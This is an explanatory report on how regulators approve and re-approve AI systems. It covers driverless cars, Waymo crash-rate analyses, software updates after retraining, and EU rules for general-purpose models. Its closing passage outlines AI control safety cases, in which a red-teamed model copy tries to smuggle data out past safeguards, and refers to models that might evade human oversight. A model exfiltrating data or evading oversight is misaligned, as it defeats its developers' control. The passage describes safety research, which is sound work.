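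Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise played ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention what happened afterwards. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff knew about the dragging but did not point it out.

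On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It said the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars in November, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a year later.

The suspension shows that an authority can act quickly when approval depends on evidence from the road. But the DMV relied on Cruise for that evidence and learned of the omission only because another agency had seen more. If the DMV had been given direct access to the car's recordings after a serious crash, the quality of an internet connection would not have mattered.

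### Exemptions and driverless parking

American federal exemptions are narrower, since they only excuse a vehicle from certain equipment rules and do not certify that its software drives well. In 2020 NHTSA exempted the delivery company Nuro's small R2 vehicle from rules on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras. The R2 carries no people and was limited to 25 mph. NHTSA allowed up to 2,500 R2s a year for two years and required Nuro to report on their performance.

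In August 2025 NHTSA exempted Zoox's robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, from federal standards so Zoox could demonstrate it on public roads. Zoox had certified that the vehicle complied with those standards, and NHTSA had opened an investigation into that claim. As part of the decision, the agency closed the investigation and Zoox agreed to remove its statements of compliance.

Europe's early driverless approvals have also been narrow. In November 2022 the KBA approved a Mercedes and Bosch system that parks cars with nobody inside, in one garage at Stuttgart airport. Bosch's sensors in the garage monitor the route and stop the car if something is in the way. The approval therefore relied partly on equipment in the building, and equipping a whole city this way would be impractical. In November 2025 the Chinese company WeRide announced that Switzerland had permitted its robotaxis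 to drive on open roads without anyone at the wheel in the Furttal, a valley near Zurich.

### Did anyone examine the network?

None of the published accounts describes an authority examining a driving network itself. RDW's list of steps covers the company, the safety concept, the simulator and the car's behaviour. RDW may have asked about the model in the confidential part of the assessment, but it has not said so.

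The authorities instead accepted evidence about the safeguards around the network. Mercedes cited backup sensors and a restriction to certain roads, Tesla cited an attentive driver, and Cruise cited a low speed limit and remote staff. In each case the authority also relied on reports submitted after approval. This approach is sensible because nobody can inspect the network like ordinary code, but each safeguard has to be tested too. Traficom has doubts about the driver as a safeguard, and the Cruise case exposed a weakness in relying on a company's own crash reports.

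The dispute over Tesla followed the same pattern. Governments negotiated over a name, a speed margin and the timing of warnings, which an official can read in a manual and a company can change in a few weeks. Traficom did raise a concern about the network that a company can't fix by changing a setting. It said that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations for which it has not been trained.

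Traficom couldn't have resolved its concern by reading the network's weights either, but it might have by asking about the training data. An authority could ask how much of the data came from icy roads, how the developer chose its examples of good driving, and which situations the developer held back for testing. The authority could then test the car in the conditions that were rarest in the data. RDW has published how many hours it tested and how many runs it made, but nothing about the network's training data.

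## What do the crash records of driverless fleets show?

People can use a crash record as evidence without understanding the network. The record comes from real streets rather than a simulator, so it includes situations that no engineer thought to test. But a company can collect it only after an authority has let its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Waymo estimates a new release's crash rate beforehand, and Favarò and colleagues write that only the later record can confirm such estimates.

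By the end of 2022, Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 0.9 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas have about 1.5 police-reported injury crashes per million miles, so even a record with no such crashes would have provided almost no evidence of safety. When California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides around the clock in August 2023, its cars had still driven only a few million miles without a driver. By the end of June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million miles, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

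### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its figures. The confidence intervals assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
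| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Over 56.7 million miles, they found 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. The latest figure, from almost five times the distance, is also 96 percent.

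### Building a human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Waymo's own rate is per car, so the human rate has to be per car too. An average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so using the number of crashes for the human rate would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is compared with human drivers.

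Waymo also adjusts for where in a city its cars drive. Its benchmark is the average of the human crash rates in each area, weighted by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. If people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times downtown (invented figures), and Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the benchmark is 5 crashes per million miles. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day in the same way, because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

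The last step adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries thanks to its cars. Without the correction, the number of injury crashes expected from human drivers falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the difference between that number and Waymo's own count falls from 841 to 513, which is still a 74 percent reduction. Some correction is reasonable, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities, so "at least" is too strong.

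The other two rows of the table have no such correction. If people also fail to report some of those crashes, Waymo's advantage in those rows is larger than the table shows.

### A check from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, paid for a separate analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person wouldn't have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people fail to report. They began with 1,692 federal records from all companies for 2021 to 2024. After removing many duplicates and making further exclusions, they had 736 crashes. They read the descriptions and judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of these to the police.

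Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent (60 to 75 percent) lower than the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent (68 to 89 percent) lower.

This is good evidence, though not fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions. Teoh and Kidd have also worked with Waymo's researchers on guidelines for such studies.

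The two analyses disagree sharply about San Francisco. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is larger there than in any of its other cities, whereas Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there, about half the reduction in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Part of the explanation is that they counted minor crashes too. But even for injury crashes alone, the human benchmarks differ by a factor of five:

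| San Francisco, injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Teoh and colleagues' analysis | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo's figure for its cars, Teoh and colleagues' for people | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% |

Teoh and colleagues included Oakland and other nearby areas in their figure for human drivers, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most and added unreported crashes. The last row deliberately combines the two figures least favourable to Waymo, and its cars still do much better than human drivers, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

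### Empty cars, newer cars and remote staff

About half of the driverless Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect using federal reports from all companies. Among crashes that involved an injury, a tow truck or an airbag, someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless cars' crashes and 66 percent of human drivers'. The figure was 44 percent when the driverless car had people in it, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap.

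Waymo replies that airbags go off in empty cars too, and its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is a strong reply because airbag deployment doesn't depend on who was in the car.

Another possible bias is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car and have better safety equipment. The insurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo employees, compared liability claims from about 25 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of the difference. An earlier study with Swiss Re, over 3.8 million miles, found 76 percent fewer property claims and no injury claims.

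Liability claims also reflect fault, since an insurer normally pays when its customer is responsible. The crash-rate comparisons count every crash regardless of fault, which is sensible because a robotaxi that brakes abruptly can cause a crash for which the driver behind is legally to blame. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40 percent less often than into human-driven cars, but the confidence interval runs from 65 percent less often to 3 percent more often.

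Judging fault from the reports is risky because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Jang used a language model to interpret the companies' descriptions of these crashes, and its results matched the damage in only seven.

Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations. The crash rates therefore measure the cars and staff together, so a company that copied the software but hired fewer or less skilled staff might not get the same results.

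### Is this enough to say anything about deaths?

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. In June 2026 it was about four million miles, less than a week's driving, short of the 275 million that a fleet would need to drive without a death to match the human rate of 2013. But its record already includes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into stopped traffic, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

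The public figures allow a rough calculation. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in at most three, since its count of three crashes with a serious injury or worse includes deaths. (It leaves out any for which the company could not obtain a police report.)

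If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, the chance of three or fewer fatal crashes would be 15 percent, of two or fewer 6 percent, and of one or none 2 percent. The result would therefore be significant at the usual 5 percent level only if no more than one of the three crashes was fatal. The human rate is also approximate, because people in these areas drive on a different mix of roads than Waymo does. The record on deaths is encouraging but not conclusive.

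Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids typical human mistakes, such as speeding. The simulations can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a computer would make, because a human driver started every crash in the sample.

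Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths too, but Koopman and Widen (2024) caution in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this kind of prediction depends on crashes being independent. A faulty software update or a power cut can affect hundreds of identical cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in the streets. A similar shared failure at higher speed could cause enough crashes in one day to cancel out years of good safety statistics.

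### What companies have to report

All of the crash-rate studies above use reports that NHTSA has required since 2021, mainly to find defects. Under its Standing General Order, a company must report a crash if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, almost any physical contact counted, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

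Since 16 June 2025, an amended order has set minimum thresholds for property damage, closer to those for police reports. This leaves researchers with much less sorting to do, but it also means that a fall in total reports after that date is not evidence of safer driving. Companies can still redact the descriptions, and the order does not require them to report mileage.

Nobody can calculate a fleet's crash rate without knowing its mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues found ten police-reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox. Ten crashes would be two and a half times the human rate if Zoox had driven one million miles, but a quarter of the human rate if it had driven ten million.

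Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. Tesla has to report crashes under the same order, but it redacted the descriptions in its early reports, so outsiders could not judge what had happened. The order doesn't apply to crashes in China, where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis. Baidu regularly announces how many rides its cars have given, but ride totals don't show how many crashes the cars have had or how many miles they have driven.

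Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, which made it possible to include every company that reports in the United States. Single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', between about a fifth and a half as large. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle about once for every eight times it was struck. The ratio is similar without Waymo, but the confidence interval is very wide. These results suggest that driverless cars fail differently from people, but they don't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often.

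### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children on or off. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, and the next month NHTSA opened an investigation. The school district in Austin then reported 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. It had already sent out an update in November, but the district reported several more cases after that.

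Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they don't appear in the injury statistics. When Waymo announced the recall, it pointed to its low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians. That figure was accurate, but it didn't address the complaint. A car that passes stopped school buses may go a long time without hitting a child, because children rarely step out at the wrong moment. The law requires drivers to stop because a child who does could be seriously injured or killed.

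The following month, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. NHTSA asked instead whether the car had been driving cautiously enough beforehand, given that it was next to a school at drop-off time. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating.

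### Why a lower average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but argue that this isn't sufficient, because an average can hide who gets hurt and why. In one of their hypotheticals, automated cars halve the number of road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a car that saves 1,000 occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but pedestrians, who gain nothing from the technology, face a greater risk.

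Waymo's data partly address this concern. The company reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86 percent fewer with cyclists and 82 percent fewer with motorcyclists, so its cars don't seem to have shifted risk onto any of these groups as a whole. Teoh and colleagues' result for cyclists is less conclusive because they counted only three crashes. The rate could be anywhere from about 60 percent lower than for human drivers to almost four times as high. Neither analysis has separate figures for children, wheelchair users or road workers, and the pedestrian total would hardly change if the cars were worse at detecting people in wheelchairs.

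Koopman and Widen's other main concern is negligence, which means failing to take the care an ordinarily prudent person would take. A human driver who runs a stop sign and kills someone can't use 20 years of careful driving as a defence, and Koopman and Widen think a computer driver shouldn't be able to either. The school-bus cases support them, since Waymo's cars were breaking a basic safety rule even though their average record was excellent. An authority therefore needs to look at individual incidents as well as crash rates. Waymo agrees in principle, and its release criteria include compliance with traffic rules.

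### The cost of waiting

The usual reply is that caution can also lead to deaths and injuries. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in a 2017 RAND report that allowing driverless cars on the road when they are only slightly safer than human drivers would save more lives than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Early in 2026, when its cars were driving over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, a three-month suspension would lead to about eleven more such crashes if people drove the same miles instead.

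For Waymo in its present cities, this is a strong argument against taking the whole fleet off the road for a fault that has injured nobody, but a much weaker one against narrow restrictions. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and the company refused. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have given up little of the safety benefit and removed most of the danger to those children.

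The argument also depends on the cars being safer. For Waymo, people could know this only after its cars had driven tens of millions of miles. A new company has no such record, and its first miles may be its most dangerous. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, when the fleet had driven far fewer miles than human drivers average per death. Koopman and Widen point out that early deployment can shift risk from future road users to present ones, who did not agree to bear it.

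## Does an approval survive retraining?

An approval is based on evidence about particular software, which developers keep changing. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, for instance, cover many releases. Engineers can usually work out which old test results still hold after they change handwritten code, but often can't after they retrain a model.

### A patch and a retrained network

When the engineer in the braking example raised the threshold from 1.2 seconds to 1.4, the rule's output changed only for times to collision between those two values, where the car now brakes and previously did not. The engineer can keep the old results for all other cases and concentrate on these.

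Retraining has no such boundary. Consider a toy pedestrian detector that adds up two cues and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5:

score = 0.6 × (upright figure) + 0.5 × (wheels)

A self-driving car's AI system mistakes parked bicycles for people, so the developer retrains it on thousands of pictures of bicycles. Retraining lowers the weight the system gives to wheels from 0.5 to 0.1.

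| | Upright figure | Wheels | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Parked bicycle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The detector now ignores bicycles and still finds people on foot, but it misses wheelchair users. Pictures of wheelchair users in the training set would have raised the weight again, but a few could not have offset thousands of pictures of bicycles.

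In a real network, the same weights help to detect many kinds of object, so retraining on one kind can affect many others. Developers can limit the change by freezing most of the weights and retraining only a few, but a small change can still do harm, as it did in the toy example, where only one weight changed. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier skills "catastrophic forgetting". In June 2026 Canada proposed adding it to the list of AI risks that a UN working group is compiling, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

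### Would the tests catch it?

Suppose a real detector goes through the same change, and the developer replays 100,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians through both versions (all figures are invented):

| | Encounters | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 100,000 | 500 | 300 |
| Wheelchair users | 200 | 2 | 10 |

The new version misses 40 percent fewer pedestrians, so it passes any test of average performance. But it misses 5 percent of wheelchair users, up from 1 percent.

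Regression tests check whether a new version still does what the old one did. They catch this loss if the developer has set a separate pass mark for wheelchair users and recorded enough of them. If the recordings include only 20 wheelchair users, the new version would have a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of detecting them all.

Separate pass marks only help groups that somebody has thought of. The developer can also list every encounter in which the old version detected the pedestrian and the new one did not. Suppose the list has 100 encounters and 8 of them involve wheelchair users, who make up 0.2 percent of all encounters. A person reading the list has a fair chance of noticing the pattern, even if nobody had labelled the wheelchairs. The list still can't include anyone who is missing from the recordings.

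A test set also becomes less useful when the developer adds its failed cases to the training data. The next version will probably pass those cases whether or not it has become better at detecting other wheelchair users, so the developer needs a steady supply of new test cases.

### What happens to the old evidence

Some of the evidence behind an approval survives retraining. The brakes, sensors and backup power supply haven't changed, so tests of those parts still count. A proof about a separate checker still holds. But the record of how often the network misses people doesn't automatically carry over. Even less carries over for an end-to-end system, because retraining can change its braking decisions as well as its detection.

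The old version's record is evidence for the new version's safety only to the extent that the developer has compared the two. Let p be the old version's failure rate per encounter, and let d be the share of encounters in which the new version fails and the old one would not have. The new version's failure rate is then at most p + d. Suppose long experience has shown that p is at most one in 10 million, and the developer replays a million encounters and finds no new failures. By the 3/n rule, d is below 3 in a million, so the new version could fail in up to 31 encounters in 10 million. This upper bound is 31 times the old version's.

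Most updates are probably improvements, though, and keeping an old network with known faults also puts people at risk. If an authority required a full set of new evidence before every update, it would delay the updates that fix faults as well as those that make the system worse.

### Who decides that a change needs approval

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Its original version (UN, 2021) defined software to include digital data as well as instructions, so a network's weights count as software. The UN's vehicle forum amended that version in November 2025.

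For every update, the manufacturer must first assess whether the change affects an approved system, whether it adds or alters functions, and whether existing test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It must record this assessment, whether it asked an authority for approval, and whether the update passed verification and validation.

Regulation 156, like many other UN regulations, requires that the authority be notified of any modification that affects the vehicle type's technical performance or its approval documents. The authority may accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for a further test report. It then confirms, extends or refuses the approval.

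Regulation 156 sets no numerical threshold for when a change needs approval. The manufacturer of the retrained detector could argue that the car still passes every track test, so the old results still apply. An authority could reply that those results came from a different network. The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles are also open to interpretation. Two vehicles belong to the same type only if they share the driving system's essential "characteristics and design", and new weights in an unchanged network structure could count as the same design or as a new characteristic.

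The UN forum's guidance, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (UNECE, 2024), says that AI updates must not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. A manufacturer could easily call the change to the detector insignificant because it affects very few encounters and improves the average, though a wheelchair user would disagree. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group that will revise Regulation 185, the new rules for automated driving, has put "system updates and thresholds" on its list of work. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that for systems approved by exemption, as Tesla's was, the work after approval includes assessing how updates affect the exemptions.

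Authorities check the manufacturer's own decisions mainly by auditing how it makes them. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the VCA, calls Regulation 156 "audit based" and very different from conventional regulations. A manufacturer's update management system needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years, as does the certificate for its safety management system. The Dutch authority can change or withdraw the update certificate earlier, according to RDW's *Software updates*. The manufacturer must report any change that affects the certificate, and the authority decides whether to make new checks. A company that sent out an update every six weeks would send about 26 under one three-year certificate.

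### What the identification number identifies

Many approved systems have a software identification number, which links the software in the car to its approval. For a lane-keeping system under Regulation 157, the number is called the R157SWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's diagnostic port, or read the software version instead if the car doesn't store the number.

The manufacturer must change the number when a modification leads to a new or extended approval. If the manufacturer decides that a retrained network needs neither, the number can stay the same, so two cars with the same number may respond differently to wheelchair users.

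For each number, the manufacturer has to keep a register of software versions, with data such as checksums for checking their integrity. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. An authority that asks for the register can therefore tell that the network has changed, but not whether the car drives differently.

UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) would extend provisions on these numbers and on updates across 13 regulations. It would also let manufacturers get separate approvals for software in cars already on the road, for example when newly built cars have different hardware. In September 2026 the responsible working party postponed the proposal to its next session.

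### Finding out on the road

If the tests miss a regression, in-service monitoring may reveal it. The European Commission defines this monitoring as evidence of safety performance in the field, from the manufacturer's data and other sources. Under the 2022 text of its regulation, a manufacturer that modifies the system to fix a significant new safety problem must report the modification within a month.

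The yearly report is less useful for judging updates, because it gives totals per hour or per kilometre for each vehicle type. Suppose a manufacturer releases six versions in a year, each in use for two months, and one of them doubles the crash rate. The yearly rate rises by only 17 percent, which could be mistaken for random variation. Figures for each software version would make the bad one much easier to find. Authorities can request the underlying data, but the yearly totals may not give them a reason to.

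Regulation 156 also requires that a car be able to return to its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails or stops partway through installation. This does not help if a new network installs correctly but drives worse than the old one.

In the United States, neither driving software nor updates to it need federal approval. If the manufacturer or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and fix them for free, and the fix can be a wireless update. Such an update can reach a whole fleet within days, whereas owners may take months to bring their cars to a workshop.

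But NHTSA does not have to approve the new software before cars receive it, and may learn only from later incidents that the update hasn't fixed the problem. In the school-bus case, Austin's school district reported further violations after Waymo's update. In April 2024, four months after Tesla recalled about two million cars to update Autopilot, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. A recall also addresses a named defect, so if retraining a network to stop for school buses made it worse at detecting wheelchair users, the recall notice would describe only the school-bus defect.

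### The Dutch proposal

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed to the UN working group on AI in vehicles that manufacturers should need an AI management system alongside their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover data, model development, verification and validation, change control and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands wants to regulate AI through these processes instead of technical requirements, so that individual products would not need special AI tests and model updates would not need re-approval. The Netherlands had earlier cited Regulation 156 and its counterpart on cybersecurity as useful precedents.

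The proposal fits how developers build models. A company produces version after version with much the same data collection, tests and release rules, so an auditor who examines these learns something about every version. Regulators could not fully re-approve each version in time, since RDW took more than 18 months to assess Tesla's system once. Auditors would also have to examine data and model development, which the European rules barely cover.

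But auditors can miss a gap in a process that looks sound, such as the lack of a pass mark for wheelchair users. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards behind the proposal, would not close that gap. According to the OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026), the standard covers how an organisation sets up, maintains and improves its AI management system. Companies in any industry can use it.

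Processes can also deteriorate between audits. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 Britain asked the same UN group to add several organisational failures to its list of risks. These failures include ineffective change management, safety processes that degrade over time, and too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it.

A run of successful updates is some reason to trust the process that produced them. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for successive projects gives a 95 percent chance that an update will be good if the previous 18 were. At one update a month, the remaining 5 percent risk would mean a bad update about every 20 months. Finding out whether an update was good also takes time on the road.

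The audit would therefore work better if it supplemented product checks rather than replaced them. An authority could run every new version on its own hidden recordings and simulated scenarios before release. This should take far less time than a new approval, and it could catch some regressions that the company's tests miss. The UN group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, so the Dutch idea is still far from becoming a rule.

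### Approving the changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already uses a compromise for medical devices that contain AI. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will retrain and test the software, the pass marks, and the risks. If a retrained version follows the plan and passes the tests, the company can release it without a new submission. For software that finds strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new makes of scanner if detection gets no worse for any listed group of patients. The company still runs the tests, and the plan will leave out any group that nobody thought of. But the FDA has reviewed the permitted changes and pass marks for that particular product, which would not happen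 in an audit of the company's processes alone. A similar plan for the pedestrian detector could let the developer retrain it on parked bicycles, but not release the new version if it missed more wheelchair users than before.

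## What comes closest to certification for general-purpose AI?

The FDA can refuse to let a company sell a stroke detector, but no law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, although nobody built them specifically for any of these tasks. Governments and companies have introduced several kinds of checks on them, mostly since 2025, but few give anyone the power to stop a release.

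### The EU's rules for uses and for models

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates a system built for a particular use separately from the general-purpose model inside it. Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, built on a model it licenses from OpenAI. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the program must meet requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The seller must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it does. OpenAI has separate duties for the model.

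For most of the listed uses, the seller does this assessment alone, signs a declaration and attaches a CE mark, which is close to how carmakers certify their own cars in the United States. An outside "notified body" is involved mainly with some biometric systems and with products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment. If the notified body refuses a certificate, the seller can't legally sell the product. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the seller planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new one, much as under the FDA's change plans.

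None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was a lack of harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025, but the first draft, on quality management, didn't reach public consultation until that October. Without a standard, the seller of the ranking program has to decide for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

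The Act leaves type-approved vehicles largely to vehicle law. It only obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules about AI safety components. One of these requirements, which would fill a gap in the rules for automated driving, is that training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Unless the Commission adds something similar to the vehicle rules, from December 2027 European law will have stricter data requirements for a program that ranks job applicants than for a car's pedestrian detector.

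### The Code of Practice

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Models with "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore crosses the line:

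6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵

Providers of such models must test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, describes how to do this. It is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating what level of risk it will accept. It tests each model for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release. Under the Code, outside evaluators should normally take part, except in cases such as when the company can't find a qualified one.

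OpenAI published its version, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presents it as an explanation of how existing practices align with the European code and California's law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The framework applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

The AI Office receives the company's report but does not approve the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers resemble NHTSA's power over defective cars more than type approval, because a company can release a model before the Commission evaluates it. Like a carmaker under ISO 21448, the company chooses its own limit on risk.

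### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that the Netherlands has cited as a model for vehicle rules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced one in January 2025. An outside auditor checks that the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it justifies doing so. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

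Suppose a company's procedures require staff to test whether each new model can help someone make or use biological weapons, and a named manager to approve the result. The auditor can confirm that the test took place and that the manager signed. But the standard sets no pass mark, so the company could follow its procedures, release a dangerous model and keep its certificate. A certificate issued in January can also cover a model that the company trains in June. If the auditor refuses or withdraws the certificate, the company may lose customers who insist on one, but it can still release models.

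European standards bodies are writing a separate quality management standard for the AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people. OpenAI describes its framework as informed by ISO/IEC 42001, which is a much weaker claim than saying an auditor has checked it.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case is supposed to argue that a particular model is safe enough, which a management certificate does not establish. In 2024 several groups proposed that AI companies use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

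Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then helped to write templates for safety cases. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues start from the claim that a model is too weak to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. The developer lists ways an attacker might use the model and picks tasks the model would have to do in each. It then tests the model on easier versions of those tasks, giving it good tools and many attempts. If the model fails these, the developer argues that it would also fail in a real attack, but this argument no longer holds once a model passes.

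In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak, Clymer and colleagues cover more capable models and claim that a model used inside an AI company could not smuggle out secret data even if it tried. To test this, a red team makes a copy of the model try to steal data and measures how often the safeguards stop it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) combines training the model to behave well with monitoring it in case the training fails, but only outlines how the two could form a safety case.

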